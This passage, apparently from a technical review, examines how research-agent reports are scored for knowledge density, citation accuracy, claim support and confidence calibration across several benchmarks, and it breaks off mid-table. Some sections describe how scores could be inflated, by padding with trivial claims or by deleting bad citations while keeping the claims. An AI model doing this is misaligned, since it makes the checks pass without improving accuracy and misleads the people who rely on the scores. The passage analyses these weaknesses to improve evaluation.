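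In *Enhancing LLMs via High-Knowledge Data Selection*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the number of specialist terms in a text, repeats included, by its length, and use the resulting density to choose training data for language models. Their densest million texts reportedly averaged 20,950 tokens (words or parts of words), while the million with the highest "coverage", a measure based on the number of different terms, averaged only 811. These two averages look swapped, because a longer text has more room for different terms and Duan and colleagues report that coverage favours books. If so, the densest texts were short, as in DeMarco's study, and not long, as the published averages imply.

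### What the correction did

To remove the effect of length, DeMarco sorted documents into three groups, with up to 288 words, 289 to 500 words, and more than 500. The corrected score compares each document only with others in its group:

FD* = (raw density − group average) / group standard deviation × source weight

The source weight ranges from 0.9 to 1, depending on the type of publication. Without it, a 600-word abstract with a raw density of 0.025 scores (0.025 − 0.015) / 0.010 = 1, because its density is one standard deviation above the average for long documents. A 250-word abstract with a raw density of 0.115 scores about 0, even though it is more than four times as dense, because its density is close to the average for short documents.

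After the correction, the correlation with length was −0.39 (p = 0.07). The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no true correlation. DeMarco describes the corrected score as "length-independent" because the p-value is above 0.05, the conventional cutoff for statistical significance.

This does not follow. A non-significant result means that the data cannot rule out a correlation of zero, and small samples often cannot rule out large correlations either. DeMarco does not state how many documents were tested, but the reported p-values imply about 22. With 22 documents, the 95% confidence interval around −0.39 runs from about −0.70 to +0.04, so the true correlation could be close to zero or nearly as strong as before the correction. A correlation of −0.39 across all 600 abstracts would have been overwhelming evidence that length still mattered.

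The averages and standard deviations behind the correction also appear to come from this small sample, and they fit the full collection badly. DeMarco expected corrected scores to fall between −3 and +3, but in one search, four of the top five documents scored 5.1, 5.5, 4.9 and 9.7. The ranking formula gives all scores above 3 the same credit for density, so the order of these four depended entirely on how similar their wording was to the query.

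The paper's abstract emphasises the result of that search, which was on whether exercise reduces cardiovascular risk. Ranking by a mixture of density and similarity put Cochrane reviews in all five top places, compared with two for similarity alone. But a passage from a Cochrane review is not always relevant to the question. DeMarco also added 200 summaries of clinical trials to the collection and ran 11 queries that each had a list of relevant passages. Of the 55 passages each method returned, 15 were relevant with ordinary similarity, 10 with keyword search and 8 with density. All three methods led to the right answer on 4 of the 11 questions.

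The gap between similarity and density had a p-value of 0.06, so chance could explain it. DeMarco acknowledges this and blames the small number of queries. The same caution should have applied to the p-value of 0.07 for length.

### Raising density without adding information

Cutting a report can raise its density even when facts are lost. Suppose an editor halves the Lopez report to 1,000 words and loses four of its 20 distinct facts. Its density rises from 10 to 16 facts per 1,000 words, whichever facts were lost. The shorter report is better if the lost facts were unsupported by their sources, but probably worse if they covered how Lopez came to run the firm.

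Density can also fall when a report gains useful facts. If an agent adds 1,000 words with eight new facts to a 2,000-word report that has 20, the density falls from 10 to 9.3 facts per 1,000 words. A reader who wanted a thorough profile might well prefer the longer report. It therefore makes sense to report the number of distinct facts and the length alongside the density, or to compare only reports of similar length.

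Padding can also raise density if it adds new claims. The Lopez report has 10 facts per 1,000 words, or one per 100 words, so any sentence of fewer than 100 words that adds a new claim will raise its score. Adding ten five-word sentences such as "Lopez is a human being" would bring it to 30 claims in 2,050 words, a density of 14.6 per 1,000 words. Merging duplicates would not remove these claims, because each one is new.

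Repeated claims inflate the count in the same way when the merging step misses them, which is most likely when a repeat is vaguer than the original. For example, if a report has already named the battery firm Lopez runs and the year she took over, "Lopez runs a battery firm" adds nothing, but it does not match either earlier claim word for word.

In 2024 Zhengping Jiang and colleagues proposed a filter called Core to deal with both problems. They had found that adding obvious or repetitive claims to a text could raise its FActScore, since such claims are nearly always true. Between extraction and scoring, Core selects claims by how distinct and informative they are. It was designed for accuracy scores, but it could also be used before calculating a density. It should remove most of the ten padding sentences from the Lopez report.

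How informative a claim is, however, depends partly on the reader. People in the battery business may already know which firm Lopez runs, but a profile still has to name it. An invented sales figure, though, would probably pass the filter because it is specific and new.

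## Checking claims against the sources a report cites

A reader should be able to catch an invented sales figure by opening the cited page and looking for it. Several teams have automated this check. Their methods share the same basic steps but differ in how they treat uncited claims and unreachable pages, and those differences alone can change a report's score by 15 to 20 percentage points.

### How FACT scores citations

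Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, published a citation check called FACT along with the benchmark's 100 research tasks. (A separate score, RACE, rates the quality of the report itself.) FACT has four steps:

1. A judge model lists every claim that has a citation, together with the address of the cited page.
2. The judge merges pairs that have the same address and state exactly the same fact.
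3. A program fetches the text of each page.
4. The judge reads the text and decides whether it gives enough evidence for the claim. The only verdicts are "support" and "not support".

Each report then gets two scores:

citation accuracy = supported pairs / all pairs

effective citations = number of supported pairs

In the invented report on Maria Lopez, 16 distinct claims have a citation. If each cites one page, there are 16 claim-page pairs. The pages support the claims in 12 of them, so citation accuracy is 12/16, or 75%, and the report has 12 effective citations. The four uncited claims affect neither score. The 12 supported pairs include both claims about the other Maria Lopez. If the judge had rejected those two, accuracy would have been 10/16, or 62.5%.

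Du and colleagues calculate an agent's citation accuracy on the whole benchmark by averaging the accuracy of its individual reports. A report with ten citations therefore counts as much as one with a hundred, and a report with no citations scores zero. If an agent gets 9 out of 10 pairs right in one report and 50 out of 100 in another, its citation accuracy is 70%, the average of 90% and 50%, although the cited pages support only 59 of its 110 pairs (54%).

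The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. With those error rates, an agent with a true accuracy of 90% would score about 87%, and one with 40% would score about 43%. The judge's mistakes therefore shrink the gaps between agents a little, but they shouldn't change the ranking unless the judge makes more mistakes on some agents' reports than on others'.

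### The results from 2025

Du and colleagues collected these reports in April and May 2025.

| | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.44% | 111.21 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.96% | 40.79 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.24% | 31.26 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.59% | 8.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search | 93.68% | 32.48 |

Gemini's reports had more than three times as many effective citations as Perplexity's, but also far more unsupported ones. Dividing the averages gives roughly 25 unsupported pairs per report for Gemini and three or four for Perplexity. A reader who plans to check every citation anyway might prefer Gemini's reports, but Perplexity's would be safer to rely on unchecked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an ordinary model with a search tool, beat Perplexity's agent on both measures.

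Effective citations are a raw count, so longer reports tend to have more of them. The count also rises when a report cites two pages for the same fact, because FACT merges duplicate claims only if they cite the same URL.

These products have all changed since then. The more recent results in this section use different measures, so they can't show whether citations have improved since 2025.

### Claims that inherit a citation

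Because FACT leaves uncited claims out of citation accuracy, deleting the four bad citations from the Lopez report but keeping the claims would raise the agent's citation accuracy from 75% to 100%.

Writers often cite a page once and then discuss it for several sentences, so it would be unfair to count every uncited claim as unsupported. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks from LG AI Research, therefore sorts claims into six types, based on whether a claim needs outside evidence and where in the report its citation is.

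| Type | Description | Does the checker open a page? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The sentence has its own citation | Yes |
| B | The citation is elsewhere in the same paragraph or section | Yes |
| C | The citation is in an earlier paragraph or section | Yes |
| D | The claim restates the report's own content, as in a conclusion | No |
| E | The claim is common knowledge or the writer's own result | No |
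| F | The claim needs a source, but the report gives none | No |

For types B and C, the checker has to work out which page to open. Han and colleagues call this back-tracking. A language model identifies the earlier sentences that a sentence depends on for its meaning, and the sentence inherits their citations:

*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ *C*(*r*₁) ∪ *C*(*r*₂) ∪ …

Here *C*(*s*) is the set of citations in sentence *s*, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the earlier sentences that *s* depends on, and *V*(*s*) is the set of pages the checker opens.

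The example is a short passage about solar cells. Its first sentence, that multi-junction cells have passed 45% efficiency in laboratories, cites a page (type A). The second sentence attributes this to layers of different semiconductors. It has no citation but depends on the first sentence, so it inherits that page (type B). A new paragraph then adds a prediction that higher efficiency will reduce the land solar farms need, which inherits the same page (type C). The last claim, that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, is unrelated to anything before it, so it is type F and the checker skips it.

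A claim that inherits a citation must still be checked against the cited page. In the example, the page reports an efficiency of 46.2% under concentrated light, which supports the opening sentence. If the page contains nothing else, the claims about layers and land will fail.

In the reports that Han and colleagues analysed, only 62.5% of the claims of types A to C had their own citation, so a checker like FACT would have missed the rest. The team estimates that back-tracking raises coverage to about 91%.

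### How reliable back-tracking is

That estimate is probably optimistic. Han and colleagues tested back-tracking on 131 claims that the model had already correctly labelled as type B or C. Back-tracking found about 74% of the right citations, and about 71% of the citations it returned were right. But the model often gets the type wrong. On 728 claims from two reports that experts labelled, the team's chosen model, GPT-5-mini, had an F1 of 67.5% across the six types. It did better (79%) at the simpler task of separating types A to C from the others.

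Han and colleagues also tried collecting every citation within a fixed distance of the claim. The widest version found 93% of the right citations, but only 56% of those it returned were right. They prefer back-tracking because it balances finding the right citations with avoiding wrong ones. Collecting more citations may be better, though, because an irrelevant page will usually just fail to support the claim and waste a little money, whereas missing the right page can make a well-supported claim look unsupported.

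The final step, judging whether a source supports a claim, is also error-prone. Two people checked 100 claims against their sources and agreed well (0.80, where 1 is full agreement). They found 82 supported and 5 unsupported; the other 13 presumably had unreadable pages. GPT-5-mini, in the configuration the team adopted, gave the right verdict 77% of the time. A judge that always answered "supported" would have been right on 82 of the 87 clear cases, or 94%. The model must therefore have rejected a fair number of supported claims, so some of the low scores in DEER may come from the checker's errors.

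The team had few unsupported claims to test on, so it made more by negating true claims or changing their numbers. The model was right 88.5% of the time on this enlarged set. Altered numbers are probably easier to spot than the errors agents make naturally, such as stating a tentative finding as settled.

DEER's main support score, claim factuality, is the share of type A, B and C claims that a source supports. For the Lopez report, this score depends on the four uncited claims. If they are all type F, the checker leaves them out and the score is 12/16, or 75%. If they all inherit a citation, the score can range from 12/20 (60%) to 16/20 (80%), depending on how many of them the inherited pages support.

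### Claims that follow from other claims

The information company Thomson Reuters uses a different method for its own research agents, described in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026), a report on the company's language models. The first step checks each claim against all the sources cited in its paragraph. A claim scores 1 if those sources support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 otherwise. The second step, called claim propagation, covers claims that the sources neither support nor contradict. A judge receives the claims that have already passed and decides whether any of them imply the remaining claim. If so, it gets full credit.

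DEER's back-tracking checks an uncited claim against a source cited earlier in the report, whereas propagation accepts the claim if it follows from earlier claims that have already been verified. Suppose the Lopez report states, with a good citation, that Lopez joined the firm in 2016 and became its head in 2021. If a later section adds that she had spent about five years there before taking over, propagation can accept this without opening a page, because it follows from the two dates. If the later section adds that she studied chemistry, propagation can't verify it, even if the page cited earlier mentions her degree. Back-tracking could verify it by reopening that page.

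Propagation can also spread mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepts 2021 as the year Lopez took over, it may then accept every claim that depends on that date.

The Thomson score averages over all the claims in a report, so an uncited claim counts as zero unless it follows from something else. If neither the rest of the paragraph nor propagation raises any of the eight unsupported or uncited claims above zero, the Lopez report scores 12/20, or 60%.

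Chen and colleagues ran models from 2026 in the same research software, on 53 legal, 48 tax and 100 journalism questions.

| Factuality | Legal | Tax | Journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest factuality on the journalism questions but the lowest completeness (0.37). Its factuality scores are far above the 47.7% that Onweller and colleagues found when they checked whether cited pages supported the same model's claims. Propagation and half credit could explain part of the gap. The two studies also used different questions, sources and research software.

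The company also trained its models with a version of this score that rated an irrelevant citation slightly worse than none (0.05 versus 0.1 per claim). During the smaller model's training, its share of uncited claims fell from about 13% to 1%, and the share that the cited sources directly supported rose from 47% to 65%. Irrelevant citations fell more slowly, from about 19% to 14%. Chen and colleagues note that choosing a relevant citation is harder to learn than attaching one.

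### Asking other models about uncited claims

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to write literature surveys on topics that experts have already covered in published ones, and it checks cited and uncited claims differently. For a cited claim, a model finds the most relevant passage on the cited page and compares the claim with it. For uncited claims, the team first removes those that are common knowledge or that the report's references already support. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each check every remaining claim against the web three times, and the majority of the six votes decides.

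| July 2025 | Cited claims per report | Source matches | Uncited claims per report | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 78.87% | 38.9 | 95.83% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 72.94% | 49.6 | 92.21% |

The uncited claims did better, but the two percentages measure different things. A true claim with the wrong link fails the check for cited claims, though it would pass the vote used for uncited ones. The uncited claims may also have been safer statements that needed no citation.

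The six votes are weaker evidence than six independent verdicts would be, because they all come from two closely related models that are likely to make some of the same mistakes. These models also judged Google's own agent. Six votes can tie, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they break ties.

### Comparing every claim with every source

When a citation fails, FACT cannot show whether the agent made the claim up or linked the wrong page. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by comparing each statement with every source the report lists, whether or not the statement cites it.

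They record the results in two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix has a 1 wherever a statement cites a source. The factual support matrix has a 1 wherever a source supports a statement. Here are both grids combined for an invented passage from the Lopez report:

| Statement | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez joined the firm in 2016 | Cited, supports | | Supports |
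| She became its head in 2021 | Supports | Cited | |
| The firm has 900 employees | Cited | | |
| It opened a second plant in 2023 | | | Supports |

Only one of the passage's three citations leads to a page that supports the statement it is attached to, so the passage's citation accuracy is 1/3. Page 1 confirms that Lopez took over in 2021, so the agent only needs to change the link for that claim. But no page gives the number of employees, so the agent should probably remove that claim.

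DeepTRACE has eight dimensions, which Venkit and colleagues based on problems that users had reported in an earlier study.

| Dimension | What it measures | Passage above |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether an answer to a debate question argues only one side | Does not apply |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided answer also has the most confident tone, 5 out of 5 | Does not apply |
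| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help answer the question | 4/4 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 1/3 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1/4 |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to cover every supported statement | 2/3 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations that lead to a supporting source | 1/3 |
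| Citation thoroughness | Share of all supporting statement and source pairs that the report cites | 1/4 |

For source necessity, pages 1 and 3 together cover the three statements that have any support, so page 2 is unnecessary. The calculation Venkit and colleagues describe does not always match their definition, because it uses an algorithm that pairs up as many statements and sources as possible. If page A supports two statements and page B supports only one of those two, page A is enough, but the algorithm can pair each page with a different statement and would then count both as necessary.

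### What DeepTRACE found

In August 2025, Venkit and colleagues asked public search engines and research agents 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

| | GPT-5 | You.com | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 54.7% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 94.8% | 80.1% |
| Overconfident answers | 15.2% | 19.6% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
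| Unsupported statements | 12.5% | 74.6% | 97.5% | 90.2% | 53.6% |
| Citation accuracy | 79.1% | 72.3% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 50.3% |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5% | 83.5% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 27.1% |

All five agents gave one-sided answers to most debate questions, though usually in a cautious tone. Copilot's answers were almost always one-sided, but none of the one-sided answers had the most confident tone, so none counted as overconfident. Perplexity's ordinary search engine was worse than its research agent in this respect, with one-sided answers to over 83% of debate questions and a very confident tone in more than 90%.

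How bad this is depends partly on the questions, which were leading. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An agent that lists reasons has done what the user asked. Venkit and colleagues still consider a one-sided answer a fault because it can trap users in an echo chamber, and they show GPT-5's agent arguing opposite sides of the same debate depending on how the question is worded. Their test is also lenient in one way, because it counts an answer as balanced even if it gives twenty arguments for one side and only one for the other.

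In Perplexity's reports, 97.5% of the relevant statements were scored as unsupported by any listed source, yet 58% of the citations were scored as accurate. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the accurate citations belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text.

The number of checks is also puzzling. Venkit and colleagues report about 80,000 judgments of whether a source supports a statement. The reports from GPT-5's agent averaged 141.6 statements and 18.3 sources, so checking every statement against every source would take about 2,600 judgments per report, or nearly 800,000 for all 303 questions. The judge may have handled many statements at once, but the paper describes a prompt with one statement and one source.

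The judge's verdicts on support correlated with human verdicts at only 0.62 on 100 cases. In a later version of the paper, Venkit and colleagues say they do not treat the judge's output as ground truth.

### Why the same agents get different scores

Three of these teams measured citation accuracy for some of the same products within about five months.

| | FACT, April–May 2025 | ReportBench, July 2025 | DeepTRACE, August 2025 |
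|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 72.9% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | Not tested | 58.0% |

OpenAI's scores are nearly identical, even though its agent ran on a newer model by August. Perplexity's agent was the most accurate of the three in FACT but scored 21 points below OpenAI's in DeepTRACE. The products changed between the two tests, which also used different questions and judges. Nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the scoring rules, and an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

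### Pages that will not open

When Venkit and colleagues tried to download the sources, about 15% of the URLs returned an error because the page had disappeared or was behind a paywall. Evaluators have to decide how to treat claims that cite such pages.

Suppose three of the 16 cited pages in the Lopez report fail to open, and two of them would have supported their claims. That leaves ten claims with confirmed support. If the evaluator counts the missing pages as failures, citation accuracy is 10/16, or 62.5%. If the evaluator leaves them out, it is 10/13, or 77%.

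DeepTRACE excludes sources it can't reach because users probably couldn't open them either. This helps an agent that invents URLs, since a made-up link returns an error and is dropped from the calculation. It can also hurt an agent, because a statement whose only good source is behind a paywall will count as unsupported.

Chen and colleagues also drop unreachable sources, but they keep the claims that cite them. A claim with no other support scores zero unless it follows from something already verified. They reason that the agent could not have read the page when it wrote the report, but the page may have gone offline later, or the site may block the checker's tool but not the agent's. In training, they catch invented sources separately by looking up each cited authority in a database.

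In DEER, the checker labels a claim "Error" when its cited page fails to load. The formula for claim factuality still includes these claims in its total, and a separate reproducibility score falls with each such page. Reporting these failures separately seems best, because readers can then see whether a low score comes from bad claims or missing pages.

### Pages that have changed

Pages that do load may have changed since the agent read them. This is often hard to detect with a commercial agent, because evaluators have only the report and its links.

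Researchers who run their own agents can save the text of each page when the agent fetches it. They can then check claims against the saved copy to test whether the agent reported its sources faithfully, and against the live page to test whether a reader can confirm the claims today. If the saved copy supports a claim but the live page doesn't, the page has probably changed.

Even when the judge has the right version of a page, it may not get all of the text. To save money, DEER's checker splits long pages into pieces of about 1,000 tokens and gives the judge only the two that seem most relevant. This cut the cost of checking 1,000 claims from $3.46 to $0.95 but lowered the judge's F1 from 91.6% to 87.3%. The judge will probably reject a claim if the supporting text is in a piece it wasn't given.

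### Partial support

A cited page may support only part of a sentence. For example, it may confirm that Lopez runs the firm but give a different year for her appointment. FACT's judge has to choose between "support" and "not support", and two reasonable judges could disagree. Splitting sentences into smaller claims reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Giving half credit for partial support avoids forcing a choice between supported and unsupported, but it changes the score. If the pages behind the Lopez report's four unsupported citations all gave partial support, its citation accuracy would rise from 75% (12/16) to 87.5% (14/16).

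The labels also need careful definitions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, includes a judge with three verdicts. The judge's instructions define "fully supported" as "most information in the statement" coming from the source, so a claim with one wrong detail might get full marks. A claim can count as partially supported even if the page contradicts a small part of it. Han and colleagues told their human checkers that the source had to state the core facts clearly and directly, including figures and causes. The same claim about Lopez could therefore pass under *DEEPRUBRIC*'s instructions but fail under Han and colleagues' rule.

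### Weak sources and DEER's information scores

A cited page can fully support a claim and still be unreliable. Like citation density, FACT's count of effective citations gives an anonymous forum post the same weight as a firm's audited accounts.

ReportBench tests the quality of sources by comparing an agent's references with those in an expert-written survey on the same topic. Of the references in OpenAI's reports, 38.5% also appeared in the survey's list, compared with 14.5% for Gemini. This measure is strict because it gives no credit for a good paper that the expert left out.

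DEER's checker classifies journals, official statistics and authoritative institutions as reliable, and personal blogs, social media posts and unverified forums as unreliable. It rates the website as a whole, so a poor study in a respectable journal would count as reliable. A source counts toward the reliability score only if it is rated reliable and supports a claim.

Han and colleagues include reliability in a broader score out of 10, which they call information integrity. The score also includes claim factuality, the share of citations and references that support their claims, the share of pages that load, and diversity, which measures how evenly the report spreads its citations over its sources. The Lopez report would get 10 for diversity if it spread its 16 citations evenly over four pages, but 4.4 if it cited one page 13 times and the other three once each.

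A second score, information sufficiency, covers quantity. One part is the share of all claims that are type A, B or C. The others are counts of valid claims, citations and references, which DEER converts to a score out of 10:

score = min(⌊(*N* − 1) / *D*⌋ + 1, 10)

*N* is the count, *D* is 15 for claims, 10 for citations and 4 for references, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The Lopez report has 12 supported claims, so it gets 1 out of 10 for claims and 2 out of 10 for citations, assuming its uncited claims are type F. It would need 136 valid claims for full marks. The formula doesn't adjust for length, so a short profile will score badly however well its sources support it.

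| | Integrity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6.97 | 6.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 6.92 | 7.62 |
| Qwen3-235B, research agent | 6.44 | 7.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research agent | 5.96 | 5.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, research agent | 5.90 | 7.61 |

Models without web access scored only 1.07 to 2.33 for integrity. Dedicated research agents did not always do better than models with an ordinary search tool. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on both measures with web search than as a research agent.

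## Checking claims across several sources and assigning confidence

A cited page can fully support a claim that is false. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a citation check handles such claims. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false in each, and linked every claim to a page that agreed with it. One false claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles, a rule that modern oils have made obsolete. The team then replaced true claims with false ones, a few at a time. The score from FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, stayed close to 100% even when all 15 claims were false. The score from a check that searched the web for evidence fell almost in proportion to the share of true claims.

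At least one pair is a flawed test because its two claims are about different quantities. The false claim is that 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, while the true claim gives a figure for the volume of all cryptocurrency transactions.

In real reports, too, better citations did not always come with higher accuracy. On questions from three benchmarks, LangChain's open-source agent had the best citation score of three systems (15.9 out of 100) but the lowest score for factual accuracy (44.6). Smolagents, another agent, scored only 4.8 for citations, mostly because it rarely gave any, but had the highest accuracy (58.2). Evaluators therefore have to look beyond the cited page to judge whether a claim is true. The simplest way is to count how many sources agree.

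### InfoMiner's confidence formula

Written as a formula, Chin's confidence score for a claim is:

confidence = sources that confirm the claim / sources that address it

InfoMiner accepts a claim if its confidence is 0.8 or above, rejects it below 0.5 and marks anything in between for further checking. If four pages discuss when Maria Lopez joined her firm and three of them give 2016, the confidence for 2016 is 3/4, or 0.75, so the claim needs another check.

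Some facts follow from others, and InfoMiner scores these with a second formula:

confidence in the conclusion = *r* × lowest confidence among the premises

Here *r* is the reasoning strength, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how firmly the premises imply the conclusion. Suppose InfoMiner assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the claim that Lopez joined in 2016 and 0.8 to the claim that she became head in 2021. It infers, with a reasoning strength of 0.95, that she had been at the firm for about five years when she became head. The conclusion gets a confidence of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Chin does not explain how to calculate the reasoning strength.

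Using the lowest confidence ignores how many other premises could be wrong. If errors in the two dates are independent, the probability that both are right is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the conclusion should get about 0.68. The difference grows with more premises. With ten independent premises at 0.9 each, the lowest confidence is still 0.9, but the probability that all ten are right is about 0.35.

### Where counting sources fails

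The formula gives a claim the same score, 1.0, whether one page addresses and confirms it or twenty pages do. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary confirmation and one imaginary contradiction to the count. One confirmation out of one then scores 2/3, or 0.67, and twenty out of twenty score 21/22, or 0.95.

InfoMiner may already make an adjustment of this kind. In Chin's case study on chip supply, four facts that only sources with a single perspective could verify got a confidence of 0.65, compared with an average of 0.89 for facts with several perspectives. The published formula would give those four facts 1.0 if their sources agreed. InfoMiner also looks for neutral evidence, but Chin does not specify whether a neutral source counts as addressing the claim. If it does, a page that mentions the firm's founding without a date would lower the confidence in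 every claimed date.

Copying is a more serious problem. Suppose the invented report dates Lopez's firm to 2015. Four pages give that year, but all copied it from one press release, and the official company register gives 2016. The confidence in 2015 is 4/5, or 0.8, just enough for InfoMiner to accept it. The register's date gets 1/5, or 0.2, so InfoMiner rejects it.

These five pages have only two independent origins, the press release and the register. If we count origins instead of pages, each date has a confidence of 0.5, and InfoMiner would look for more evidence. Chin requires sources to be independent, but the formula doesn't test whether they are.

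### Averaging after the doubtful claims have gone

A report's average confidence depends on which claims the evaluator includes. For example, a system might collect ten claims, of which five score 1.0, two score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and two score 0.2.

| Claims in the average | Number | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10 | 0.76 |
| Without those below 0.5 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Only those at 0.8 or above | 7 | 0.94 |

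The mean rises from 0.76 to 0.94 although no claim has gained any evidence. Chin averages over "cross-validated facts" but does not specify whether these include rejected ones. If they don't, the average cannot fall below 0.8 however poor the research is, and InfoMiner's simulated 0.92 is less impressive than it looks.

Removing doubtful claims may well improve a report, but it may also remove true claims that few websites mention. Evaluators should therefore give the number of claims a system dropped alongside the average.

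### Working out who copied whom

Database researchers studied this problem long before research agents existed and named it truth discovery. TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, estimates the reliability of websites and the confidence of facts together. A site's trustworthiness, *t*, is the average confidence of the facts it provides. In the basic version, the confidence of a fact that *n* sites provide is:

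confidence = 1 − (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂) … (1 − *t*ₙ)

The program repeats the two calculations until the numbers stabilize. The formula treats the sites as independent, so four sites with a trustworthiness of 0.5 give a fact a confidence of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, even if three of them copied the fourth. Yin and colleagues scale the scores down to allow for copying, but they do not try to identify the copies.

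False news can spread by copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines, which made the company's shares fall sharply before anyone corrected it.

In the same year, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, showed how to detect copying from the data alone. Their example has five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is right about all of them, while sources 4 and 5 copied most of their entries from source 3. A majority vote gets these three researchers wrong:

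| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dewitt | Microsoft | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true value, which is weak evidence because accurate sources will agree anyway. Independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake, because there are many ways to be wrong. Dong and colleagues estimate the probability of copying using three quantities: the error rate *ε*, the number of possible false values *n*, and the chance *c* that a copier copied any given entry.

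| Chance that two sources share | If independent | If one copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | (1 − *ε*)² | *c*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *ε*)² |
| The same false value | *ε*² / *n* | *cε* + (1 − *c*)*ε*² / *n* |

Suppose sources have an error rate of 0.2, there are ten possible false values, and a copier copies each value with probability 0.8. Two independent sources then share the true value 64% of the time, compared with 77% for a copier and its source, so each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2. Independent sources share the same false value 0.4% of the time, compared with 16% for a copier and its source, so each shared mistake multiplies the odds by about 40. If the initial probability of copying is 20%, five shared true values raise it to 38%, while three shared true values and two shared mistakes raise it to 99.9%.

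The method then reduces the votes of likely copiers. Without sources 4 and 5, Microsoft and Google each win by two votes to one, and Carey's three possible employers are tied. Source 1 has been the most accurate so far, so giving it more weight settles the tie correctly. Detecting copied mistakes requires knowing which values are false, but judging which values are false depends on knowing which sources copied. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between the two estimates, using the latest result of each to update the other.

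For Lopez's firm, the press release is not among the five pages. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) calls this co-copying and lists it among the more complex cases. One approximation is to treat the oldest of the four pages as the original, with a full vote, and the other three as copies. If the chance of copying is 0.8, each copy keeps 0.2 of a vote. The year 2015 then has 1.6 votes against 1 for 2016, and its confidence falls from 0.8 to 1.6/2.6, or 0.62. InfoMiner would no longer accept 2015, but that year would still win a vote. To prefer the register, the method also needs the information that registers are more reliable than press releases on such dates.

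These methods suit large tables, such as the catalogues of online bookshops, where two sources may share thousands of entries. A research agent often has a handful of pages with one or two facts in common, too few to estimate an error rate. It might do better with other clues, such as identical wording or a link to the press release. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* describes a similar shortcut for Twitter, where researchers used follower lists and retweets to identify related accounts.

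Sources that disagree may still have copied from one another. Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that a copier may take only some of a source's entries, reformat them or fail to update them when the source changes.

### Testing whether 0.9 means nine in ten

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often claims with that score are true. For example, about nine in ten claims scored 0.9 should be true. InfoMiner's formula measures agreement between sources, and 80% agreement need not mean an 80% chance of truth.

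To test calibration, evaluators need claims whose truth they can check independently. They group the claims by confidence score and compare each group's average score with the share of its claims that are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group. Suppose a system gives 100 claims a score of 0.9, of which 60 are true, and another 100 a score of 0.6, of which 50 are true. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.2.

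An agent can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, if 37% of its answers are right and it gives every answer a confidence of 37%, its ECE is zero. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of search agents, therefore also reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give an AUC of 0.5.

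Recent tests have found research agents to be badly overconfident. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, trained small Qwen models to search Wikipedia and answer short questions from eight datasets. They asked each model for its confidence in its answers. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
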